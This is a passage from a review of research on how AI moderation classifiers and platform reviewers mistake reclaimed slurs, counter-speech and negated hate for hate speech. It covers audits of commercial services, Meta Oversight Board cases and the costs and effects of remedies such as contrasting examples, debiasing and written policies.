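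The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts, so a program that always gave that label would have been right about 59% of the time. With a longer prompt, GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, but no other system did with any prompt. Neither general models nor moderation systems were consistently better.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it clearly failed to distinguish them. But its developers built it mainly to assess requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang treated its "harmful request" label as "derogatory". They also counted any post that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe as derogatory. A guard model can flag a post for reasons unrelated to the slur, such as sexual content, though for Llama Guard the category was nearly always hate. The results are a fair warning to platforms that want to reuse these systems,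 but they don't measure how well the systems do their original job.

Chance and Chang also report written reasons from Omni-Moderation, which is puzzling because they describe it as a service that returns probability scores. They explain only that it produces text "through its integrated configuration". They say it shares a base model with GPT-4o, so a general model may have written the text. Until they explain the set-up, the labels and written reasons are weak evidence about the service that OpenAI's customers use. The paper's analysis of the hate and harassment scores doesn't have this problem. Many reclaimed posts had high scores, while many derogatory uses of the b-word scored close to zero for hate.

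### What the definitions changed

With the longer prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, F1 for reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, a small chat model. Chance and Chang ran Llama Guard and WildGuard in only one version each and describe both as impossible to steer. But operators can edit the list of harm categories in Llama Guard's prompt, so the audit doesn't show how Llama Guard would classify posts under a policy that exempts reclaimed slurs.

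ShieldGemma's F1 rose the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after Chance and Chang added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The change lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. But for the n-word the reductions were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word derogatory posts' scores fell more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from greater leniency towards all posts, and lowering every score by a fixed amount might have worked nearly as well. The new F1 is also below the 0.74 that a program would get by calling every post reclaimed.

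Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more clearly than their decisions. With the basic prompt, the explanations referred to features such as emoji, hashtags and playful wording. With the longer prompt, they repeated the prompt's vocabulary, whichever label the model had chosen. For example, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic term in explanations for labelling a use of the n-word *derogatory*.

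Only the longer prompt told the models to assume that a post's author was in-group, which the annotators had assumed when deciding whether a slur was reclaimed. When annotators made no assumption about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the use derogatory, but when they assumed an in-group author, the majority considered about 59% of the same posts reclaimed. A model given the basic prompt could therefore be marked wrong for a sensible answer about an unknown author. Some of the improvement with the longer prompt may also come from the assumption rather than the definitions.

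### How good could a score be?

No classifier can reliably match labels that another group of annotators would not reproduce. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how strongly the average answers of one panel of *k* people would correlate with those of another panel of the same size:

reliability = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

Here α is the agreement between individuals. Suppose there are six annotators for each post. With the alphas for reclaimed use, the reliability is about 0.62 for the b-word and 0.39 for the f-word. For the n-word it is zero, if the slightly negative alpha is treated as zero. (The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no answers.)

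The models' agreement with the annotators was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang suggest that the models are least able to understand language reclaimed within Black communities, and that this may reflect the priorities of the people who built them. They may be right, but unreliable labels would produce the same ranking even if a model interpreted all three slurs equally well. If two panels of Black annotators would not agree with each other about the n-word, we can learn very little about the model from a kappa near zero.

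Other evidence that classifiers treat the n-word harshly doesn't depend on those labels. Perspective API's minimum score of 0.40 doesn't involve annotators, and WildGuard flags nearly everything, however the posts are labelled. It is therefore well established that some systems flag the word too readily, but it is still unknown whether they are worse at telling its two uses apart.

The audited models are also old. They include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, all released in 2024. Newer models follow instructions much better and may make better use of a statement about the author. The little evidence on current models comes from the *HATECHECK* test suite, on which GLM-5.3-Flash apparently misread about four in ten reclaimed uses of the n-word. Annotators agreed closely on that suite, so unreliable labels can't explain GLM's errors.

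### Effects on readers

A reclaimed slur can upset even a reader who knows that the author meant it kindly. One interviewee in Chance and colleagues' study said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response" to such words. They wondered whether protecting one reader by removing a post would be worth the harm to others who use the word, and did not know what a better system would look like. Another pointed out that people within the group can use the n-word to look down on members of a lower class.

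There is also evidence of benefits. Alcántara and colleagues cite research by Adam Galinsky and others showing that people who apply a derogatory label to themselves can seem more powerful, both to themselves and to others, and that this can weaken the label's stigma. But a word that has lost some of its stigma on average can still distress particular readers, especially those who have heard it during an assault.

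The question about reporting comes closest to measuring what readers want, but it combines several judgements. An annotator may dislike a post and still not want software to report it, or may want it reported because of its effect on someone else. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to ask readers how a post affected them, and to vary what those readers know about the author. Even if a post hurt readers, a platform could put a warning over the word, as with quoted slurs, instead of penalising the author. It could also let readers filter the word, but a reader who blocks the n-word to avoid racist abuse also loses friendly posts that use it.

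### Should annotators' disagreement be kept?

Most datasets reduce several annotators' answers to one majority label. Chance and colleagues argue that for reclaimed slurs this discards real disagreement, because group members experience the word differently. Suppose six members judge two posts. All six call the first harmless, but only four say this about the second. Both posts get the label "harmless", so a classifier that flags either makes one error, even though two of the six members would agree with flagging the second post and none with flagging the first.

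A majority label can also hide the views of a minority within the group. If most annotators of the f-word were cisgender gay men, they could outvote trans annotators who experience the word differently, and the dataset would still count as "labelled by the community". Researchers can check for this if they keep every annotator's answer.

The opposite approach treats unusual labels as mistakes. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) built a filter for noisy labels into their system for the MultiPRIDE competition. The system scored 0.04 higher than the organisers' BERT-type model in English and 0.01 higher in Italian, but 0.02 lower in Spanish. It was also trained on extra data made by translating posts into another language and back, so the filter's own effect is unclear.

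Some labels in that competition look wrong. In one English post, the writer says they use a slur for trans people all the time, but only as short for a car's transmission. The majority label is "reclaimed". Keeping the individual answers to such a post would preserve a misunderstanding rather than a difference in values.

The best way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If an annotator didn't recognise a song lyric, the remedy is to supply the missing context and ask again. But when annotators understand the post and still disagree, more explanation won't produce a single correct answer. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help to distinguish these cases, because someone with a settled view should repeat it, while someone who guessed often won't.

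Keeping each annotator's answer also takes more annotators than most projects pay for. If three of six people would report a post, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole community who would report it runs from about 12% to 88%. A classifier trained to predict such shares can average out some of this error over many posts, but the share for any single post is too uncertain to settle a dispute about that post.

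A platform still has to decide what to do with each post. If it has the individual answers, it can choose what share of community members must want a post removed. For example, it could remove an in-group author's post only if it expects at least four in five members to want that. With a majority label, the threshold is one half, usually without anyone having argued for it.

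## What happens in commercial services and on platforms?

Many websites send each post to a commercial service and act on the scores it returns. Few train their own classifier or ask community members about individual posts. Researchers can test the commercial services by sending them texts, but they can't do this with the systems that Facebook and Instagram run internally, so evidence about those systems comes mostly from published rules, company statistics and contested removals.

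### Five services on the same texts

For an audit published in 2025, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, between March and August 2024. The texts came from four public collections, each about half hateful: long online comments (Civil Comments), short posts with explicit language (HateXplain), posts that imply a stereotype (SBIC) and partly machine-written statements about minorities (ToxiGen).

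A service's error rate depended heavily on the dataset. Perspective API flagged 1% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, 3% in Civil Comments, 22% in SBIC and 42% in HateXplain. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the service ranks a toxic text above a harmless one 97–99% of the time. The audit found 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but only 70–83% on the other three datasets.

To find out what the services react to, Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. The researchers also used SHAP, which hides the words of a text in many combinations and averages how much each word changes the score. The words "gay", "muslim" and "kill" were among those that contributed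 most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. This is weaker evidence than the word swaps, because the researchers applied SHAP only to texts that the services got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the same words mattered less in correct decisions.

Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen by cause, using the SHAP results as a guide. The last three columns of the table give the shares that involved counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negation.

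| Service | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged (%) | Harmless HateXplain posts flagged (%) | Counter-speech (% of sorted errors) | Reclaimed slurs (% of sorted errors) | Negation (% of sorted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 | 44 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Google | 39 | 77 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 16 | 61 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 41 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Perspective API | 1 | 42 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

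These are shares of each service's errors, so they depend partly on how common each kind of text is in the collections. Suppose a service wrongly flags 500 harmless texts, and 40 of them (8%) are counter-speech. If the collection contains 50 pieces of counter-speech, the service's failure rate on them is 80%, but with 1,000 pieces it would be 4%. The low figures for negation therefore don't mean that the services handle it well. In 2020, Perspective API flagged 96% of the negated hate in *HATECHECK*, yet negation accounts for 5% of its errors here, probably because these collections contain few such sentences.

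The three kinds of speech together caused 9% to 16% of each service's categorized errors. More errors came from neutral sentences that name a group and from descriptions of hateful events or ideas that don't endorse them. These made up 22% of Perspective API's errors and 53% of Google's.

The differences between services are less reliable. Google's service flagged nearly twice as many harmless HateXplain posts as OpenAI's. If both had flagged the same reclaimed slurs, these would make up about half as large a share of Google's errors, but not zero. Either Google's service is unusually good at recognising reclaimed slurs, which is hard to believe of one that flagged 77% of harmless posts, or the researchers sorted similar posts into different categories. They had a separate category for slurs and swearing in other harmless contexts, and the category for reclaimed slurs also included harmless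 words that look like slurs. The two researchers' agreement on a trial batch was substantial but far from complete (kappa 0.61), and each then sorted half of the remaining texts alone. The samples are also small, averaging fewer than 200 errors per service, so 5% is about nine texts.

The codebook also describes the negation category, for false positives, as hate expressed by negating something positive, which can't be a false positive because it is hate. The definition for missed hate has the opposite mistake, so the two definitions were presumably swapped in print.

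### The choice of supplier

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested whether different systems treat the same sentence alike. They generated about 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a phrase, sometimes followed by a call to harm the group. Most are hateful, but about 319,000 are positive and 60,000 neutral. They sent the sentences to the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, to Perspective API and to four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

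Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective API to 0.94 with Mistral's service. Part of this gap may reflect how each system scales its scores. Scaling is less likely to explain the differences on positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [SLUR]s are great people". When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. OpenAI's service appears to flag texts that score above about 0.40, so it typically would not have flagged these.

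Neither result is clearly wrong. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate, because the slur insults the people the sentence praises. But a member of the group could write such a sentence with pride, and the sentence doesn't show who wrote it. The researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so the scores reflect each model's default. A website that switched from one of these systems to the other could end up treating slurs differently without anyone rewriting its policy.

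OpenAI's low scores don't show that its service recognises reclaimed slurs, either. In Chance and Chang's audit, the service gave high scores to many real posts containing reclaimed slurs. The phrase "great people" signals approval more clearly than people usually do when they joke with friends.

The systems in both studies have since changed or are about to close. Hartmann and colleagues tested an OpenAI moderation model from March 2023, a Google service built on the language model PaLM 2, and Perspective API's BERT-type models. (One table in the audit lists the BERT-type models under Amazon, but its columns don't line up with those of the fuller table in the appendix.) Fasching and Lelkes tested OpenAI's next moderation model, which customers access as "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI can replace the model behind that name, so two audits of the same service may have tested different models.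 The general language models are also several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated either study with successors such as Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool". The company stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and won't help customers move to another service.

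In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study the Perspective API. Much of what researchers know about how classifiers misread counter-speech and reclaimed slurs comes from tests of this service, but two of its undocumented features make the results harder to interpret.

Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. In 2023, a team led by Luiza Pozzobon rescored a well-known set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and only 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Results from 2020 and 2024 may therefore come from quite different models.

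The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If someone quoted a long piece of abuse and condemned it afterwards, the score may have reflected the abuse alone. *HATECHECK* sentences are too short to reveal this problem.

To preserve some of Perspective API's output, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with those scores, but after December nobody will be able to run new tests of negation or reclaimed slurs on the service.

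Detoxify, the most popular free alternative to Perspective API, is unlikely to solve these problems. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and they warn in the documentation that it may count swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's eighteen. Guard models allow an exception for counter-speech, but the result then depends on the operator's prompt, and few operators publish theirs.

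### The same classifiers as filters for training data

Companies have also used toxicity classifiers to filter training data for language models. Google and DeepMind have reported scoring training texts with Perspective API and discarding those it flagged, and Cohere has described a similar process. A false positive here removes a harmless text from the training data, and its author never finds out. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that such filters disproportionately remove African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, which leaves models worse at understanding the people who write that way. If so, the filters could contribute to the errors that platforms now hope language models will avoid. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much filtering affects a model's ability to recognise a reclaimed slur. Researchers who tested the finished model with the same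 classifier could also miss the damage, because it would again count the missing kinds of text as toxic. Of the papers in the review, 29 used Perspective API to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

### Written exceptions and actual removals

Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use for moderation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Their published rules, however, make allowances for the kinds of speech that classifiers misread. Meta makes exceptions for people who repeat hateful speech "in order to condemn the speech or report on it" and for those who use slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way", provided their intention is clear. TikTok's 2023 policy, as quoted by Gligorić and colleagues, also permits counter-speech that does not harass anyone.

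The best public evidence of how Meta applies its exceptions comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on those posts but can decline its wider recommendations.

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quotes an army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children. The artist wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness" to the story of unmarked graves found at a similar school in Canada.

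According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* (2021), two of Meta's classifiers flagged the artist's post. One analysed its content and identified a possible rule violation, but with low confidence. The other predicted that many people would see it, and because of the possible harm, the system sent it to a human reviewer. That reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. No user had reported the post. Meta restored it only after the Board took up the case.

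A higher threshold for automatic deletion would not have kept this post up, because a person deleted it. The system sent it for review partly because it was likely to spread. Under such a rule, reviewers get more chances to misjudge counter-speech the more widely it spreads.

The second case involves both quotation and reclaimed slurs. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption explained that the user did not "condone or encourage the use of these words" and wanted to reclaim their power. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes five reviews by moderators who were all fluent in Arabic:

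| Review | What prompted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user's report of nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A user's report of sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The author's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | A user's report of hate speech | Removed |
| 5 | The author's second appeal | Stayed removed |

Meta finally restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and sent it to an internal team. The Board found that both exceptions clearly applied. If these five moderators had been labelling training data, their majority label would have been "hate speech", and a classifier trained on it would have learned the error.

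It's not clear why so many reviewers got these posts wrong, because Meta does not ask moderators to record their reasons. The Oversight Board points to guidance that told moderators to err on the side of removal when a user's intention was unclear. In the Arabic case, the guidance was also available only in English, and the Board recommended translating it into the dialects that moderators use.

At the time, Meta required people to "clearly indicate their intent". The Oversight Board held that they did not need to state it explicitly if the context made it clear. The current wording requires only that the intention be clear, which is closer to the Board's view. But moderators can judge context only if they can see it. In September 2025, a Brazilian user posted nine images on Instagram about lesbian couples of older generations, and Meta removed one of them. That image contained no slur, according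 to the Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*. Two of the other images contained a slur, used with pride. In an earlier case, the Board had found that Meta's review system did not show moderators all the images in a multi-image post.

Lists of slurs cause another kind of error. In January 2024, Meta listed a word from Kenyan political debate as a slur against Kikuyu people. Its software later removed a comment containing the word, and Meta gave the author a strike. A moderator upheld the removal on appeal. After the Oversight Board asked about the word, Meta took it off the list in July 2025 and restored the comment. The software had applied the list correctly, so a better language model enforcing the same list would have made the same mistake.

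### After January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced changes to its hate speech rules and promised fewer mistaken removals. The Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* reports. The exceptions for reclaimed slurs did not change, according to the Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*.

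For hateful conduct and many other categories, Meta now relies more on user reports and less on software that searches for violations. This should reduce the number of harmless posts that a classifier flags by itself, but it won't necessarily protect reclaimed slurs, because hostile users can report them. The owner of the Arabic account told the Board that homophobic trolls reported its content en masse.

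Wrongful removals have continued. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts from April to November 2025, all of which Meta restored after the Board asked about them:

- In Greece, a drag queen described their own walk and clothes with the Greek equivalent of the f-word.
- In Germany, a user filming themselves in Berlin applied a Turkish equivalent to themselves.
- In Ecuador, a user greeted a friend with a word that people have used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people.
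- In the United States, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's lyrics by replacing the n-word with a slur for white people.
- In India, a video told the story of a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name includes the name of a Dalit community, which is also a casteist slur.

The Indian case is especially hard for a word list to handle, because nobody can tell that story without using the word. The Greek and Turkish cases should be easier, because the speakers openly refer to themselves.

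These cases show that the written exceptions were still failing in several languages months after the January 2025 change. They can't show whether such errors have become more or less common since then, because the Board chooses only a few cases from the appeals it receives, and it chose these because Meta had made a mistake. The Board also doesn't explain in its decision whether software or a moderator removed each post.

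### Who bears the errors

The drag performer in the Board's earlier ruling had described themselves with a form of the f-word in a caption. They told the Board that the post helped them get bookings, so they could have lost income as well as an audience if it was removed.

Studies of classifiers suggest that such errors affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and others, which found that Perspective API systematically flagged too much speech by LGBTQIA+ communities and too much counter-speech. Dorn and colleagues found the same problem in newer language models, using tests based on tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Neither study shows how many of these people's posts a platform removed.

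The same groups can also receive too little protection. In the 2025 audit, all five services missed a lot of implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, while flagging harmless posts about them. A gay user might therefore have a joke with friends removed and still see a politely worded attack on gay people. A service can't fix both problems by moving a single threshold.

Hartmann and colleagues describe research by Heung and others in which wrongful removals of posts about disability led creators to censor themselves or withdraw from a platform. Removal statistics don't count the posts that people decide not to write.

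Some users are also less likely than others to get an error corrected. The Oversight Board points out that Meta's employees can flag only the wrongful removals they see. They are less likely to see posts in languages other than English, or posts by and for groups with few members on Meta's staff. Four of the five posts in the 2026 decision were in other languages, and their authors had to take their complaints to the Board.

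### What outsiders cannot measure

To calculate how often a platform mistakenly removes posts that use reclaimed slurs, a researcher would need to know how many such posts people write and how many the platform removes. Platforms publish neither number. Researchers who collect public posts miss those the platform has already removed, and they usually can't tell which of the remaining posts it has demoted.

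The precision figures that Meta publishes don't measure what share of reclaimed slurs it removes. Even a separate figure for slurs would give only the share of removals that were correct. If 100 out of 1,000 removed posts were reclaimed uses taken down by mistake, precision would be 90% whether those 100 were nearly all the reclaimed uses on the platform or a tiny fraction of them.

In September 2024, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of hate speech enforcement in a form that allowed comparisons between languages and regions. Meta first offered to share global accuracy data with the Board in confidence, then postponed the assessment until it had finished changing its enforcement. By June 2026 it had launched a first version of a new system for measuring precision and reviewers' performance, but according to the Board, Meta had not yet shared any data from it.

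The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which could eventually allow them to examine removed posts. But Hartmann and colleagues note that this right does not cover separate suppliers of moderation services such as Jigsaw, even though Jigsaw's owner, Google, has to comply.

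## Which remedies reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

An operator can change how it trains a classifier, what instructions and information the classifier receives, and what happens to a post after it is flagged. No single remedy suits all three kinds of harmless post.

| Remedy | Negated hate | Counter-speech | Reclaimed slurs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting training examples | Strong | Good if the writer openly condemns the abuse | Weak | Skilled people to write and check examples |
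| Debiasing during training | Little evidence | Little evidence | Weak | Accuracy on ordinary posts |
| Written policy for a language model | Helps if the model understands the sentence but flags it anyway | Strong in capable models | Mixed | Computing, and sensitivity to wording |
| Context | Rarely needed | Useful for short or sarcastic replies | Strong in principle | Privacy and false claims |
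| Review, appeals and milder sanctions | Rarely needed | Useful for unclear cases | Useful if the author can explain | Reviewers' time and delay |

### Better judgement or more leniency?

Any classifier will flag less counter-speech if it flags less of everything, so a fall in false positives doesn't show that a remedy works. In this invented example, the harmless posts are all counter-speech.

| | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts caught |
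|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, threshold 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| Original classifier, threshold 0.7 | 20% | 80% |
| After remedy A, threshold 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| After remedy B, threshold 0.5 | 20% | 88% |

Remedy A halves the false positives, but so does raising the threshold, which takes no extra work. Only remedy B makes the classifier better at distinguishing hateful posts from harmless ones. A tester can check this by plotting the share of hateful posts caught against the share of harmless posts flagged at every threshold, then comparing the curves from before and after the remedy. The area under each curve is the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. Lowering every score by the same amount can raise F1 without changing this area, so ShieldGemma's higher F1 after its policy change was weak evidence that it had become better at distinguishing the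 posts.

Some language models return only a label, so there is no threshold to adjust. A cruder check is to compare a remedy with ignoring some flags at random. Ignoring half of them would halve both the wrong flags and the right ones, so a useful remedy has to remove a larger proportion of the wrong flags than of the right ones. The longest prompt that Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 passes this check easily, since it removed 83% of the wrong flags on counter-speech and 3% of the right flags on hate.

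### Contrasting training examples

A classifier can't separate a hateful text from a harmless one by learning which words are bad if the two share nearly all their words. *Learning from the Worst* describes a way to produce many such texts. Twenty trained annotators tried to write texts that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong. After each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier on the annotators' texts. From the second round on, half of the new texts were made by changing other texts as little as possible to reverse the correct label. For example, annotators negated an attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK") or quoted it and commented on it.

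In the first round, 64.6% of the harmless texts fooled the classifier. By the fourth, 23.7% did, although the annotators had become more skilled. (These figures follow the paper's table, which agrees with its totals; the prose swaps them with the figures for hateful texts.) Accuracy on *HATECHECK* rose from 60% to 95%, and was 93% on the harmless cases. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 94%, close to the 95–97% that Wang and Song measured for much larger language models in 2026.

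The *HATECHECK* result probably overstates how well the classifier works. In the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, many of which *HATECHECK* also tests. In addition, 21 entries are identical to *HATECHECK* cases apart from capitals and punctuation. The classifier's macro F1 was only 76 on the fourth round's test texts, about half of which were by people whose writing it had not seen in training. That is still much better than the first classifier's 61 on the same texts.

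Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, took their contrasting examples from the test suite itself. They fine-tuned BERT on parts of *HATECHECK* and tested it on the rest. When they left out one test but kept related ones, accuracy on the missing test improved. For instance, a model trained on negated hate could do better on hate phrased with a negation. But when they left out a whole class of tests, such as everything involving negation, accuracy on that class fell slightly, though not significantly.

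The models also got worse at classifying ordinary tweets. One tweet was a request for a scholarship, written with a space between every letter. A model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the extra training and 1% afterwards. In *HATECHECK*, only hateful texts have spaced-out letters, so the model had learned a new shortcut, which was to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

Contrasting examples are a good remedy for negated hate if they cover many forms of negation and the operator mixes them with ordinary posts. Templates alone are not enough. *Learning from the Worst* banned them after the second round because the classifier learned them too easily. The project took four months and paid each annotator £16 an hour, and a second person checked every altered text. For counter-speech, writers also need to produce posts that quote abuse and agree with it. Otherwise the classifier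 may learn that quotation marks make a post harmless.

Reclaimed slurs often can't have a contrasting example at all, because the same words are friendly from one person and insulting from another.

### Debiasing during training

Writing new examples is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use existing data to make a classifier rely less on certain words. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested two approaches on 86,000 labelled tweets.

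One approach trains two models together. The first uses only the number of listed words, such as slurs and swear words, in a tweet, while the second uses the whole tweet. In a simplified version, the program adds the two models' outputs and converts the total into a score. Suppose the word counter outputs 2 for a tweet with a slur and the full model starts at 0. The joint score is then 0.88. If the tweet is hateful, the error is only 0.12, and training barely changes the full model. If the tweet is harmless, the error is 0.88, and training changes the full model a lot. The full model therefore learns mainly from tweets that the word counter gets wrong. After training, the researchers discard the word counter.

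This reduced the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. The model also did better, though still poorly, on a separate set of toxic sentences with hardly any swearing, so it had not merely become more lenient.

Without debiasing, the false positive rate for tweets with slurs and other potentially offensive group names was 86%. One version of the method left the rate unchanged, and another lowered it to 71%. All the published rates are consistent with only 14 harmless tweets, which would mean that wrong flags fell from 12 to 10. The study shows that classifiers flag such tweets far too often, but it can't show whether debiasing helps with reclaimed slurs.

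The other approach trains on only the third of the tweets that are hardest or most ambiguous for a model. Accuracy stayed about as high, but the false positive rate on slurs didn't change.

Neither approach did much to reduce the gap between Black and white users. Among tweets whose authors had reported their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Debiasing for dialect reduced the gap to 5.1 points, and simply training on a random third of the data reduced it to 5.0.

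Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in English typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 tweets, 12% of those labelled toxic in the dialect. A classifier trained on the new labels had a gap of 3.7 points. The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes they checked, but they advise against relabelling tweets this way in practice. They recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect, which costs more but addresses the source of the error.

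Later results give little reason to expect debiasing alone to do better. The debiased model ToxDect, for example, still flagged about half of Jin and colleagues' harmless texts that expressed a negative emotion.

### Written policies

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe how giving a language model a written policy moves the policy's meaning from annotators' labels to the prompt. In the older process, a classifier learns from the labels of annotators who interpret the policy, so one careless label makes little difference. When the prompt has to contain the whole policy, a small change to the text can affect every decision.

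The Spotify researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests, rewriting the same policy in several styles. A version with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.0%) but gave different labels to some of the same requests. An operator who tidies up a prompt could therefore change which posts it removes without changing average accuracy. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and recording every edit and the reason for it.

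They also warn that operators may start writing the rules that a model follows most easily. "Remove every post containing [SLUR]" is much easier to enforce consistently than "allow [SLUR] when members of the group use it with affection".

More detailed policies seem to help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models that read text and images increasingly detailed versions of the social network Bluesky's rules. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of banned categories roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. But the published figures imply that only about 24 of those posts were harmful, and that Gemini 3.5 found 16 of them while wrongly flagging about 13 others. The categories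 also include pornography and self-harm, so these results are weak evidence about hate speech specifically.

Guard models did worse than general ones. With Bluesky's policy in place of its own, Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer of the random posts (7.5%, down from 11.5%) and caught more of the harmful ones (50%, up from 42%). Since both kinds of error fell, the new policy must have made the model somewhat more accurate. This is evidence against Chance and Chang's view that such models can't be steered, although they tested the previous version of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4 still had a much lower F1 than the general model it is based on (0.24 compared with 0.44). Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

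A model may also repeat its earlier decisions after it is given a new policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, first asked two small models to remove or allow 500 tweets without a policy, then told them to remove only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. Llama 3.1 still removed 49% of the tweets it had removed before, and Mistral 27%. These figures overstate how often the models failed to follow the new policy, because they appear to include tweets that it also bans. Of the 500 tweets, 150 were labelled as hate speech. If the policy covers all 150, they could account for most of Llama's 183 unchanged removals and all of Mistral's 110.

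For counter-speech, a written exception clearly helped GPT-4 but helped Llama 3 much less. For reclaimed slurs, definitions helped some models and hurt others in a test by Chance and Chang. In that test, 141 of the 300 posts come from the *Learning from the Worst* dataset. People invented these posts to fool a classifier, so they may be harder to classify than typical posts.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models that take a written policy and a text, reason step by step, and return a decision with the reasoning. OpenAI reports good results on its own moderation data and results similar to those of its larger models on a set of chatbot queries. Neither test isolates negated hate, counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, and nobody appears to have published one that does. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples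 can still be more accurate than these models.

Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 judge their 4,000 posts, and up to $63 for GPT-5.6, or between 1 and 2 cents a post. At those rates, the 500 million requests that Perspective API handled each day in 2021 would cost between $6 million and $8 million a day. Text without images would cost less, and prices are falling quickly. Adding examples of past decisions to the prompt nearly tripled Gemini's cost without improving its results.

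OpenAI reduces the computation internally by using a small, fast classifier to select which texts the slower model checks. This suits counter-speech and negated hate because a small classifier tends to flag both, and the slower model can then clear them. In the invented table of thresholds near the start, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 670 of 10,000 posts, so the slower model would check less than 7% of them. It could correct wrong flags but would not receive the hateful posts that the first classifier missed.

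### When is an exception worth the missed hate?

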